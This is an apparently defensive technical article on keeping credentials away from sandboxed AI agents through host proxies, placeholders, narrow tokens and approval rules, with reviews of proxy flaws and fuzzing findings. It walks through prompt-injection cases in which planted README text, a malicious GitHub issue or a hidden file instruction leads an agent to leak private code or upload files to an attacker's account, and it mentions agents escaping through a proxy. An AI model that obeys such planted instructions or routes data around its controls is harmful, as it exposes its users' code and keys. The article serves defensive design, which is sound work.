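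An owner could use both a placeholder and a honeytoken. The placeholder lets the job run and reveals some attempts to use it where it doesn't belong, while a honeytoken in the guest could reveal a thief who collects every credential they can find, as the Nx script did. The honeytoken must give access to nothing of value, and its alert must reach someone who can stop the job.

### Credentials that a header swap cannot handle

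#### OAuth logins

In an OAuth login, the user signs in through a browser, and the service gives the program an access token that usually expires fairly soon. It often also gives a refresh token, which the program later exchanges for a new access token. Both tokens arrive in the service's reply, so a proxy that only changes the headers of outgoing requests does not keep them out of the guest.

Docker's proxy handles the token exchange on the host, keeps the real tokens there, and gives sentinel values to the guest at the first login and at each refresh. It does not make the exchange over unencrypted HTTP. A kit's author can turn off the masking with the `passthrough` setting, which sends the real tokens into the sandbox. The owner should check for that setting before using an unfamiliar kit, because someone who steals a refresh token can often use it to get new access tokens for a long time.

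#### SSH keys

To log in over SSH, a program proves that it has a private key by signing data from the connection. It never sends the key, so the proxy has nothing to replace. Developers often use an SSH agent, a small program that holds private keys and signs data for other programs.

Docker forwards the host's SSH agent into the guest by default, although kits in its newest format have to request it. Programs in the guest can request signatures to upload code over SSH or sign commits, but they can't read the key.

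SSH agent forwarding is less strict than a header binding. An ordinary SSH agent signs for any server that accepts the key, so only the network policy limits where a compromised AI agent can log in. An owner who uses GitHub over HTTPS can turn forwarding off. Otherwise, it is safer to load a key that only one service accepts, and some SSH agents can also require confirmation before each signature. Tracekit Box does not support SSH, so it does not have this risk.

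#### Signed requests to AWS

AWS does not receive the caller's secret key with each request. The program uses the key to calculate a signature, AWS repeats the calculation with its own copy, and the two results must match. The method is called Signature Version 4, or SigV4. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key:

```
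k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, time, scope and hash of the request)
```

If the guest signs an AWS request with a placeholder secret key, the signature is wrong, and the proxy can't swap in the real key because the request doesn't contain the placeholder. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* therefore has the proxy sign the request again. The program in the guest signs as usual with its fake key. The proxy then reads the region and service from the request, removes the invalid signature and calculates a valid one with the real key.

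OpenShell does the same, but the owner names the service in the policy, and the proxy takes the region from the host name. The proxy must read the whole body before it can include it in the signature, so NVIDIA limits such requests to 10 MiB. The proxy can handle larger uploads by signing only the headers and passing the body straight through. TLS still protects the body between the proxy and AWS. OpenShell can't reproduce the method of signing each piece of a long upload separately.

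#### Database passwords

The proxies from Docker, NVIDIA and Ghosh swap credentials only in HTTP requests, and most databases use their own protocols instead. Finding and replacing the password would not work for many databases anyway, because the password often does not appear in the traffic. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, normally has the program answer a random challenge that it can solve only if it knows the password. A broker would have to implement the database's protocol, log in with the real password itself and then relay the agent's queries.

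The running example can avoid this problem. If the failing test needs a database, the owner can start an empty one inside the guest, with a password that protects nothing. If a job needs real data, the simplest choice is a temporary account that can read only the necessary tables, since the agent may leak its password. Alternatively, a small web service on the host can hold the password and run a fixed set of queries. The proxy can then supply the service's credential in an ordinary header, but the service takes input from hostile code and must be secured as carefully as the proxy.

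## Hiding a credential and limiting what it can do

The main objection to credential brokering is that a compromised agent can misuse a token without reading it. The host proxy adds the token to any request that fits its rules, and it can't detect whether the agent is acting for an attacker. According to @IT, Docker makes the same point about the SSH keys it forwards.

This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists it separately from token theft, in which the attacker copies a credential and uses it somewhere else. Brokering prevents the theft, but limiting misuse takes a narrower token or stricter rules. The rival view is that a token that is narrow enough hardly needs hiding.

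### What a compromised agent can still do on GitHub

In the running example, the owner has bound the GitHub token to api.github.com and to the Authorization header. Suppose it is a broad personal token that covers 40 repositories. If the agent obeys the planted README, it could do any of the following through the proxy with only the placeholder:

- read the other 39 repositories and copy private code into a public one
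- change or delete code in any repository where the token can write
- merge its own pull request, unless GitHub requires a review first
- give another account access to a repository, if the token has administrative rights.

The last is the most serious because the new account's access would outlast both the guest and the token. Opening a pull request doesn't require administrative rights, so the owner can prevent this by issuing a token without those rights.

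*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case of this kind of misuse, in which an attacker posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. Ganesan attributes the damage to a single token that gave the agent access to every repository the user could reach. A placeholder would not have helped, because the attacker never needed a copy of the token.

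### The Corvic vault experiment

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well brokering hides a credential. The researchers work for Corvic AI and tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, which binds each key to one host.

On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside Corvic's sandbox, one with a key for the economic data service FRED and one with a GitHub credential. The experiments made 16 checks in seven areas, and the researchers wrote down the expected result of each in advance:

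- five checks of whether the vault tied the credential to the right host
- two checks each of environment variables, files, the code's view of its own requests, disclosure to other sites, and cloud metadata addresses
- one check that an authorised request worked.

All 16 gave the expected result. GitHub accepted a request from code that had no token. Three websites that return a caller's request headers returned no token. The request to FRED failed because FRED takes its key in the web address, and Corvic's settings put it in a header. No key leaked, but a real job would have stopped there. The researchers scored that failure separately from the security checks.

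In the experiment, code that searched the usual places found no credential. The experiment was small, had no repeated trials, and did not cover redirects or DNS rebinding. None of the checks tested whether a compromised agent could misuse the GitHub credential through the vault. Kenney and colleagues instead estimated that risk by rating the likelihood and impact of each threat from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The table lists five of their eight threats.

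| Threat | Score without the vault | Score with the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Code sends the credential to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds the credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token elsewhere | 20 | 8 |
| Planted instructions steer the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The credential has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. But even with an interest in the product, the researchers rated excess permissions as the threat it reduces least. Storing a token in a vault doesn't remove its permission to delete a repository.

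### The case for short-lived, narrow tokens

The rival view is that the owner should limit the token first. If a token can only open pull requests in one repository and expires after an hour, it matters much less who reads it. A thief could do little with it that a compromised agent couldn't already do through a proxy.

This approach is also simpler than brokering. The guest doesn't need to trust an extra certificate authority, no proxy has to decrypt its traffic, and programs that accept only a particular certificate keep working. Most importantly, GitHub enforces the token's limits on its own servers, so a forgotten route out of the guest or a bug in the owner's proxy can't remove them.

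Dantuluri and Sundi estimated the benefit of limiting a token to one task, using a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. In each of 2,000 random scenarios, an attacker controlled a sub-agent, an agent that does part of a job for another agent. The attacker could perform all 8,100 actions when the sub-agent had the main agent's broad token, but an average of only 1.5 when the sub-agent had a token for its own task.

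The simulation's set-up determined the size of that difference, because the narrow tokens permitted exactly the assigned task and the broad ones permitted everything. The result shows the most that narrowing tokens could achieve, and real services rarely offer tokens that fit a task so closely. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

Short-lived tokens are also far from universal. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Some of the services behind the fixed-key servers may offer something better, but an owner who runs such a server unmodified can't use it.

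### The Credential Broker for Agents draft

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) develops the rival view in detail. Hartman submitted it as an individual draft in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has an expiry date of 30 September. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF's page for this one lists no working group or other official stream behind it.

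The draft compares three models.

| | Model A: proxy | Model B: short-lived token | Model C: real key, revoked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No real credential | A token that lasts seconds or minutes | The long-lived key |
| Who sends the credential to the service | The broker | The agent | The agent |
| What the service must support | Nothing special | Short-lived tokens | Revocation of keys |
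| Main weakness | Every request depends on the broker | An attacker can use the token until it expires | The key stays valid if revocation fails |
| Hartman's advice | Use as a fallback | Use wherever possible | Avoid, except for old services |

The proxies in Docker Sandboxes and Tracekit Box follow Model A. Hartman prefers Model B because the agent calls the service directly, so the broker can't slow down or interrupt every request.

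#### Separating the decision from the delivery

Hartman divides the broker into two programs. The policy decision point decides whether the agent may have a credential but can't read any. The credential delivery point can read the credentials but acts only on signed decisions from the first program. In the running example, Model B would work like this:

1. The agent sends the decision point a signed request that names the service, the action, the repository and how long it needs access.
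2. The decision point checks the agent's identity, compares the request with its rules and the agent's usual behaviour, and asks a person if the rules require it.
3. If the answer is yes, the decision point sends a signed approval to the delivery point.
4. The delivery point takes the long-lived credential from a vault, uses it to get a short-lived token from GitHub for that one repository, and erases the credential from its memory.
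5. The agent uses the token to open the pull request on GitHub.
6. The token expires. The agent can't renew it and has to start again if it needs another.

This split limits the damage from a flaw in the decision point, which reads requests from a possibly hostile agent. An attacker who took over the decision point would not have the long-lived credential. But an attacker who controlled both the agent and the decision point could approve the agent's requests and collect valid short-lived tokens. A flaw in the delivery point would expose the credentials themselves, so Hartman rates that component as the most valuable target in the design.

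Tracekit Box divides the work in a similar way, with a signer that approves connections and a proxy that adds the token. The signer decides whether to allow a connection to GitHub as a whole, while Hartman's decision point decides whether to allow a particular action.

#### The argument for making the proxy the main model

In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta argues that Hartman's order should be reversed and that most companies should start with Model A. Posta promotes a commercial Model A proxy, but the argument is sound. In Model B, the agent still holds a working credential, which a compromised agent can send to an attacker within seconds. Many services also cannot issue short-lived tokens on demand.

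Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a later IETF draft, likewise aims to keep the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents.

### Tokens tied to a key

Hartman's protection against stolen tokens is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a standard that the IETF published in 2023. Unlike a bearer token, a DPoP token works only with a matching private key:

1. The agent program creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
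2. The issuer ties the token to the public key.
3. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement of the request's method, address and time.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key and refuses the request if they don't match.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature, so the token is useless on another machine.

DPoP needs support from both the issuer and the service. According to Posta, GitHub's personal tokens, API keys and most OAuth tokens for online services work without it. For a service that doesn't support DPoP, Hartman has the broker check the signature and then add the real credential itself, as in Model A. Hartman's full design and Posta's therefore handle the pull request in the running example in much the same way. Hartman is inconsistent about whether DPoP is optional, requiring it in one passage but leaving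 it out of the minimum version in another.

The private key also has to be out of the attacker's reach. In Hartman's design the agent creates the key, and Hartman concedes that an attacker who copies both the key and the token defeats the protection. In the threat model used here, the attacker controls everything in the guest and can copy both. Dantuluri and Sundi found the same limit in their system, where a stolen token worked for an attacker who could also present the victim's identity.

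Ganesan proposes keeping the key in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip, which signs data but never releases the key. A separate program, which the agent can't control, determines what the hardware signs. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

Even a perfectly protected key proves only which agent sent a request. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that planted instructions can take over a verified agent mid-session. The agent's signatures would still be valid, and GitHub would accept its requests.

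### Repositories and hours of exposure

The table below uses made-up figures. It multiplies the number of repositories a token covers by the number of hours an attacker could use it. In each case, the attacker takes over the guest at the start of a one-hour session, nobody revokes the token, and the owner deletes the guest at the end.

| Design | Calculation | Repository-hours | Where the attacker can use the token |
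|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day token for 40 repositories, in the guest | 40 × 90 × 24 | 86,400 | Anywhere |
| One-hour token for one repository, in the guest | 1 × 1 | 1 | Anywhere |
| Placeholder for the 90-day token for 40 repositories | 40 × 1 | 40 | Only in the guest, through the proxy |
| Placeholder for the one-hour token for one repository | 1 × 1 | 1 | Only in the guest, through the proxy |

Hiding the broad token reduces the exposure from 86,400 repository-hours to 40. Replacing the broad token with the narrow one reduces the exposure to 1, without any proxy. By this measure, an owner who can do only one of the two should narrow the token.

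The measure counts every hour as equally harmful, so it overstates the benefit of brokering against an attacker who wants to copy code. A compromised agent could copy 40 repositories well within the hour, and the owner would gain little from the other 2,159 hours of protection. The number of repositories therefore matters more than the number of hours for preventing leaks, although hours matter more when the attacker wants to return later and change something.

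The two narrow designs have the same score, but the placeholder is safer. A thief who uses a real token from another machine bypasses the owner's proxy and its rules, approvals and records. With a placeholder, every request has to go through the proxy.

None of the figures covers an escape from the guest. The broad token stays on the host for its full 90 days, so an attacker who reached the host could get all 86,400 repository-hours of access. The narrow designs partly share this problem, because something outside the guest has to hold the long-lived credential used to obtain the one-hour tokens.

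Context's *Agents with zero credentials* (2026) describes a commercial product that combines the two approaches. Each guest gets a key that covers only the actions the owner granted for one task. The key expires with the session and works only at Context's proxy, which checks each request against the grant before adding the real credential. Context acknowledges that a compromised guest could still do everything the task allows.

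### Temporary credentials in an intact microVM

Two flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for building and running agents, show why a credential's permissions matter so much once the credential is inside the guest. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs an agent's code in a Firecracker microVM. If a customer attaches an execution role, which is a set of AWS permissions, AWS supplies temporary credentials for that role inside the microVM.

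The flaws were in a function that installs Python packages. It put the package's name into a command without checking the name strictly enough, so an attacker who could influence the name could run other commands in the sandbox. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) announced the first flaw and a fix in version 1.6.1. The security company BeyondTrust found a way around that fix. In July, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) announced a second fix in version 1.18.1.

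According to Infosecurity Magazine, BeyondTrust published its full account on 28 September and reported that it had read the role's temporary credentials from inside the sandbox. The attack did not breach the Firecracker boundary. It required a package name the attacker could influence, a vulnerable version, and an attached role. AWS scored both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a newer one. It advises customers to upgrade and never to pass the function a package name from a model or an untrusted source.

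An owner who expects hostile code should worry more about the role than about the flaws, because they already assume that the attacker can run commands in the guest, and those commands could read the role's credentials even in a fully updated version. The damage then depends on what the role permits. BeyondTrust also warned that the attacker's activity could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs, so the owner might not notice it before the credentials expired.

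BeyondTrust recommends attaching a role to code only if it needs AWS, and keeping that role narrow. An owner who runs agents locally could also use a proxy that signs AWS requests on the host, as Varlock and OpenShell do, so the real key never enters the guest.

### Rules on methods, branches and approvals

A token can be only as narrow as the service allows. A proxy that reads requests can add finer limits of its own.

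#### Methods and paths

Every web request has a method, such as GET to read something or POST to create something, and a path that identifies what it acts on. For the job in the running example, the owner could give the proxy three rules for api.github.com:

- allow GET requests for paths under /repos/example-org/shop
- allow POST requests to /repos/example-org/shop/pulls
- refuse everything else.

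The agent could then read the project and open its pull request. It couldn't merge the pull request, which takes a different method and path, or read the other 39 repositories, even if the real token covered them.

Vercel lets an owner add a credential only to requests that match a chosen pattern. The owner should also refuse requests that don't match, because if the proxy only leaves the credential out, a request carrying an attacker's own token could still get through.

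Such rules work poorly when a service uses one address for everything. GitHub's second API, which uses a query language called GraphQL, receives every operation as a POST request to the same path. The proxy would have to interpret the body of each request to tell a harmless query from a deletion. Blocking that path is safer, but it breaks tools that depend on it, including the pull request command in GitHub's command-line program.

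#### Branches

An agent that pushes its own code needs write access to the repository, and a rule on URL paths can't limit that access to one branch. Git sends the branch name in the body of the request, in Git's own format, so the proxy has to parse that format. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks that the agent is pushing only to the branch configured for the job before attaching the GitHub token.

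GitHub can also protect chosen branches on its own servers. An owner can use this alongside the proxy, because GitHub's protection remains if the proxy has a flaw. The agent's token must not include the right to change the branch protection settings.

#### Approval for writes

The owner can also let the agent read freely and have a person approve each change. Hartman proposes three levels of approval, based on risk. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically. For moderate-risk requests, it notifies a person and refuses if nobody answers within a time limit, five minutes by default. High-risk requests, such as deletions, require the person to confirm with a security key or similar device.

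NVIDIA's warning about people who approve prompts without reading them also applies here. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts, although many of those requests were no doubt harmless. Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can make, pausing after a run of approvals, and occasionally testing the approver with a harmless request that looks suspicious. A job that ends in one pull request needs only one approval, so a person can reasonably be expected to read what they are approving.

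Hartman's draft bars the decision point from considering the agent's stated reason for a request, because a compromised agent could write a persuasive one, but it shows that reason to the human approver. Hartman rates the remaining risk from misleading reasons as none, overlooking that they could persuade the approver. Showing the approver the actual request, including the text and code the agent wants to send, would be safer. Ganesan proposes that each approval be digitally signed for one exact action, so that the agent can't get approval for one request and send another.

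### Permitted requests that serve an attacker

Even precise rules cover only an agent's actions, not its reasons for them. The proxy can confirm that the agent is opening a pull request in the right repository, but it can't confirm that the code is free of hidden weaknesses.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. In Ganesan's GitHub case, the agent was allowed to read private repositories and write to a public one. Each action could have been part of a legitimate job, but together they published private code. An owner can prevent that combination by giving each job a token for only one repository. If that repository is private, only people with access to it can see what the agent posts with the token.

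A similar problem arises when an agent reads too much data. Reading one customer's record may be part of the task, while reading every record is probably theft, but a rule that judges each request separately allows both. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and listed limiting this accumulated access among the main unsolved problems. A cap on the number of requests or the amount of data would stop the crudest bulk copying, but an agent could still leak a password in one short comment.

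Context claims that an agent told to steal a customer list would fail because its key doesn't authorise a bulk export, but this is true only if the agent's task doesn't need the list. An agent assigned to analyse all the customers must be able to read the whole list, so the owner has to rely on controlling where the results can go.

### Uploads to an attacker's account on an allowed service

A token with narrow permissions limits what the agent can do on its owner's account, but it doesn't stop the agent from using an attacker's token to upload the owner's data to a service on the allowlist.

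*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated how an attacker could steal files through Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine with a network allowlist that included Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the destination was on the list.

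Anthropic now regards each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because it opens every function of that service to the agent. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because, Anthropic explains, its own servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. A proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could also distinguish them, and a compromised agent with full control of the virtual machine couldn't switch it off.

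Overwriting the header, as Docker and Vercel do, can prevent the same attack, because the upload would go to the owner's Anthropic account. Coda, a platform for documents and small applications, applies a similar rule to extensions written by outside developers. A reply to Rickard_Abraham in the Coda forum thread *Disappearing header issue* explains that the platform removes any login header an extension sets. Otherwise, an extension could read a user's data and send it to its developer's account.

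Some services accept a credential in more than one header, or in the web address. If the proxy overwrites only one of these, the attacker's key could remain in another. The proxy should remove or refuse credentials everywhere the service accepts them.

These rules protect only services whose traffic the proxy decrypts. In the running example, the owner has bound secrets to GitHub and the model API but not to the package registry, which supplies public packages without a login. Tracekit Box doesn't decrypt the registry's traffic by default, so it wouldn't detect it if the agent published the private source code there as a package under the attacker's account. The owner can prevent this by having the proxy decrypt the registry's traffic and allow only downloads, or by taking the public registry off the allowlist and supplying the packages from a read-only copy.

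## How credential proxies have failed

Each rule about methods, hosts or uploads adds to what the host proxy must read and decide. The proxy also holds the owner's real credentials, and much of its input comes from code that may be hostile. Brokering may therefore only move the risk from many programs in the guest to one program on the host.

The case for brokering is that one program is easier to check than everything an agent runs. If the token is in the guest, every package the agent installs can read it, and the packages differ from job to job. If a proxy holds the token, an attacker has to exploit a flaw to steal it. The part of Tracekit Box that handles connections and secrets has about 4,600 lines of code, and Ghosh wrote almost as many lines of tests for it.

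However, one flaw in the proxy can expose every credential it holds. The proxy also depends on other people's code, so its size understates how much code could contain such a flaw. Ghosh's proxy uses the standard library of the Go programming language to read web requests, and the proxy's most serious flaw arose from how that library read one of them.

Brokering therefore prevents the easiest kind of theft but makes the proxy a more valuable target. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the proxy holds only the credentials a job needs. An owner who stores a dozen keys in the proxy for a job that uses one exposes the other eleven to the proxy's flaws for no benefit.

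The flaws described below could make the proxy send a credential to the wrong place or let one back into the guest. The proxy kept running normally, and none of the flaws let an attacker take it over.

### A Docker approval that did not cover the destination

*CVE-2026-136998*, a report by Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs, describes a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes handled kits, its packages of agent settings. After an owner approved a kit once, a later update to the kit could send the owner's real API key to an attacker. The flaw affected every version from 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November.

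Docker introduced the flaw along with the approval system. When an owner approved a kit's request for a credential, Docker saved the service's name and the approved domains. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), Docker never read the saved domains again. It checked only that an approval existed for the service, and the proxy then sent the credential to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed.

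Kennedy demonstrated this on his own machine with a dummy key and a test server. He first approved a kit for api.anthropic.com alone. An updated version of the kit triggered no new approval prompt, and the proxy sent the key to his server unencrypted. The approval remained in force even after he deleted the sandbox.

The network allowlist would not have stopped the theft, because the updated kit could also add the attacker's server to the list without a prompt. One file controlled both barriers. The threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't control the host, but here the host applied settings that an outsider had written. Even an honest author's kit could carry such an update, because an attacker could steal the author's publishing token, as happened with Nx.

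Docker's log recorded the connection as allowed but not that the proxy had added a key to it. An administrator who checked the log afterwards would have found only an ordinary entry, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site that relayed BleepingComputer's account. Tracekit Box records the credential's name and the host each time a credential is used, which would make a redirected key much easier to spot.

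Thirteen built-in services shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only Anthropic. He found that some other checks worked, since a kit could not impersonate a built-in agent and the approval prompt still declined by default. His research did not cover Docker's cloud sandboxes, which keep their secrets in a separate store.

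Nobody had reported an attack using the flaw when The Hacker News described it on 1 December. Kennedy first scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, then lowered the score to 8.2 because the owner downloads the malicious kit as a file, rather than the attacker reaching the machine over the network. On a newer version of the scale, Kennedy scores it 6.9 and Docker scores it 5.6. They disagree on whether to count harm to the account behind the stolen key. Counting it makes sense for an owner, since the proxy was protecting that account.

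#### The fix

Version 0.55.0 enforces the destinations the owner approved, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth logins. The table shows the difference for a kit that the owner has approved to use an Anthropic key.

| Situation | Before the fix | Version 0.55.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The kit sends the key to the approved domain | The proxy adds the key | The proxy adds the key |
| An update lists a new domain | The proxy adds the key for the new domain | The proxy does not add the key without a new approval |
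| The saved approval contains no domain | The proxy adds the key | Docker treats the approval as missing |

In general, an approval must cover the credential and the destination together, and the proxy must request a new approval when either changes. An update that changes neither can go through without a prompt, so the owner is less likely to start approving requests without reading them.

The rule also matters for settings stored in a project's repository. In Tracekit Box, an owner can list secrets and their permitted hosts in tkbox.yaml, at the top of the repository. Anyone who can change that file could cause a token to be sent to a different host in the next run. Ghosh requires explicit consent before an agent's changes to the file reach the owner's copy, but the owner should also read the file before running someone else's repository.

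### Replacing keys that may have leaked

SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises owners to upgrade, review the approvals they have granted, and replace their keys if they detect suspicious activity. PCQuest also recommends watching bills and repository activity. But waiting for suspicious activity before replacing a key is risky.

Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 container images with decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 images, strangers used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds and had used all of them within 15 minutes.

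After each image appeared, strangers briefly tested the OpenAI keys, then left them alone for several weeks. About a month after the last image, one key received 143 requests in less than a day, which emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves resell working keys and leave them idle until a buyer uses them.

Automated programs constantly search public images, so these times don't apply directly to a key that a kit sends to one attacker. The delay with the OpenAI keys is more relevant because it shows that a stolen key can go unused for weeks. An owner who ran third-party kits on an affected version of Docker Sandboxes should therefore replace the keys those kits could use, even if the bills look normal.

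In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and nobody used those keys for requests that consumed paid tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. This is further evidence for giving the proxy narrow credentials.

The owner must revoke the old key with the service that issued it, because a thief can still use that key after the copy on the host is changed. According to Docker's documentation from before the flaw, a changed global secret applies only to sandboxes created afterwards, so the owner also has to recreate any running sandboxes.

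### Four flaws that fuzzing found in Tracekit Box

Docker's flaw did not depend on malformed input, so fuzzing would probably not have exposed it. Fuzzing produced nine findings in Tracekit Box, and Ghosh has fixed them all.

Each of Ghosh's 15 fuzz targets checks that a stated property holds for one part of the system. Five cover the network proxy, and the others cover messages from the guest, the changes an agent sends back, command lines, disk images and settings. These checks matter because a proxy can leak a token without crashing. For example, one target splits a reply containing secrets at arbitrary points and checks that the masked reply has the same length and contains none of the secrets.

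Four of the nine findings, which Ghosh labels F2, F3, F4 and B2, could have let a real credential out through the proxy.

#### Two readings of one request

Ghosh considers F3 the most serious. A web request can name its destination in more than one place. For one unusual form of request, Go's library found no host in the first line, so the proxy's check had nothing to reject. The proxy then forwarded the request with the real token in its header and another site's name in its first line.

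The request still went to the approved host. But large services often use a front-end server to pass requests on to other machines, and if that server relied on the request's first line, it could have sent the token to the other site. Ghosh's record would have shown only the approved host. Tracekit Box now refuses such requests.

This kind of flaw can occur wherever one program checks a message and another acts on it. The remedy is to refuse any message that the two could read differently. Ghosh also tests for such differences in other parts of the system. One target reads the opening message of a TLS connection in three ways and requires all three to give the same host name. Another compares how Tracekit Box and Git read a code change.

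#### Replies that contained the secret

The other three flaws affected the masking of tokens in replies, so they mattered only if a server repeated the caller's token.

In F2, the proxy passed on the body of a reply without masking it if the server sent a status code below 100, the lowest valid value. The status code is a number at the start of a reply that indicates the result, such as 404 for a missing page. The proxy now returns an error if the code is below 100.

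In F4, the mask could combine with the text beside it to form the secret again. Suppose the secret is `*ab` and the proxy replaces each of its characters with an asterisk. A reply containing `*abab` becomes `***ab`, and the last three characters are the secret. Ghosh's fix prevents masks from forming part of a match.

B2 occurred when one secret contained another. If the secrets were `abc` and `xabcy`, masking the shorter first would turn the longer into `x***y` and leave part of it visible. This mistake was possible because the proxy reads long replies in pieces. A fuzzing run found B2 after the main campaign had ended, which is a good reason to keep fuzzing a proxy after its release. Ghosh now runs every fuzzing target each night.

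### The 13 end-to-end checks

Ghosh also tests the complete system with a real guest, proxy and signer. On 26 October 2026, all 13 checks passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the guest.

| Area | Number | What the checks confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 4 | A command runs; a command stops when the user interrupts it; a command stops when the user's client program dies; the signer refuses a command meant to kill the signer |
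| Project files | 1 | The guest's copy leaves out the credential file and the Git history |
| Network | 4 | The guest has no network card; an unlisted host waits for approval; a package installs from an allowed registry; the proxy refuses the cloud metadata address |
| Secrets | 2 | The bound host receives the real value; the proxy blocks the placeholder in another header |
| Changes and records | 2 | The agent's edits appear for review; the owner can apply them and verify the signed record |

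Each check covers one example of what the system is meant to guarantee. The two checks on secrets use ordinary requests, so neither would have caught the four flaws above. A check that changed a secret's destination after the owner had approved it would have exposed Docker's flaw, but none of the checks does this.

Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet asked a capable agent to try to escape from Tracekit Box, and proposes such a study as future work. The test would be realistic because OpenAI's agents escaped through a proxy in July 2026.

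### A placeholder used in another guest

A placeholder is useless to an outsider, but it might work in another guest on the same host. Suppose an owner runs two agents and gives only one of them access to GitHub. If both guests share a proxy that accepts any placeholder it recognises, the agent with access could leave its placeholder in a shared folder, and the other could use it to reach GitHub.

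The remedy is to accept a placeholder only from the guest that received it. Ghosh gives each guest its own proxy and random placeholder, so a copied placeholder should fail anywhere else. The proxy closes when the guest begins to stop. However, none of the 13 checks tests a placeholder in a second guest.

With Docker's stored secrets, an attacker gains nothing by copying a placeholder, because the proxy adds the key whether or not the placeholder is present. The owner therefore has to control which sandboxes can use each secret. The Hacker News reports that stored secrets are global by default, so anyone who steals a key has the one that every sandbox on the machine uses. Docker also lets an owner store a secret for a single sandbox, which is safer when jobs need different services.

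If two guests can communicate, these limits don't stop a compromised agent in one from relaying requests for the other. The relayed requests would reach the proxy from the right guest with the right placeholder. Guests should therefore share no folders or network unless their jobs require it.

### Secrets exposed on the host

Brokering protects credentials from code in the guest but not from a malicious program on the host. If the owner installs a package like the compromised Nx release outside the guest, its script can search the host for the real tokens.

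#### Environment variables and logs

If the owner has not stored a key, Docker's proxy can read it from an environment variable on the host. Docker warns that these variables are unencrypted and visible to other programs running as the same user. Typing a key in a command also exposes it to those programs and saves it in the shell's history of past commands. Docker recommends using the operating system's keychain, and its command for storing a secret can prompt for the key so that the user doesn't have to type it in the command itself.

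Ghosh's examples also read the GitHub token from an environment variable on the host. An owner who does this should set the variable only for the command that starts the guest, because a variable set in a startup file is passed to nearly every program the owner runs.

Secrets can also end up in error messages, which people often save in logs or paste into requests for help. In another of Ghosh's nine findings, F6, if an owner pasted a token into the wrong part of a setting, the resulting error could repeat part of the token. Tracekit Box no longer quotes that part of the setting in errors, and it removes secrets and placeholders from the settings it records.

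#### Other programs of the same user

Ghosh provides a restricted interface to Tracekit Box's daemon for software that manages agents on the host. The software can use it to reduce the permissions in the owner's settings, but not to extend them or to copy an agent's changes back to the repository.

That restriction fails if the software can run ordinary commands as the daemon's user, because the daemon accepts requests from any program running as that user. Ghosh therefore advises running the software as a different user. The signer should also have its own user, since any program running as the same user could forge a record. In Ghosh's evaluation, the signer always ran as the daemon's user, so the records show that nobody altered them after signing, but not that every entry was genuine.

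### When the policy service stops

A proxy may depend on a separate policy service to approve each connection, as Tracekit Box's proxy depends on its signer. If that service stops, the proxy can either let traffic through (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Failing open is dangerous with a hostile agent, which could crash or overload the service to gain unrestricted access.

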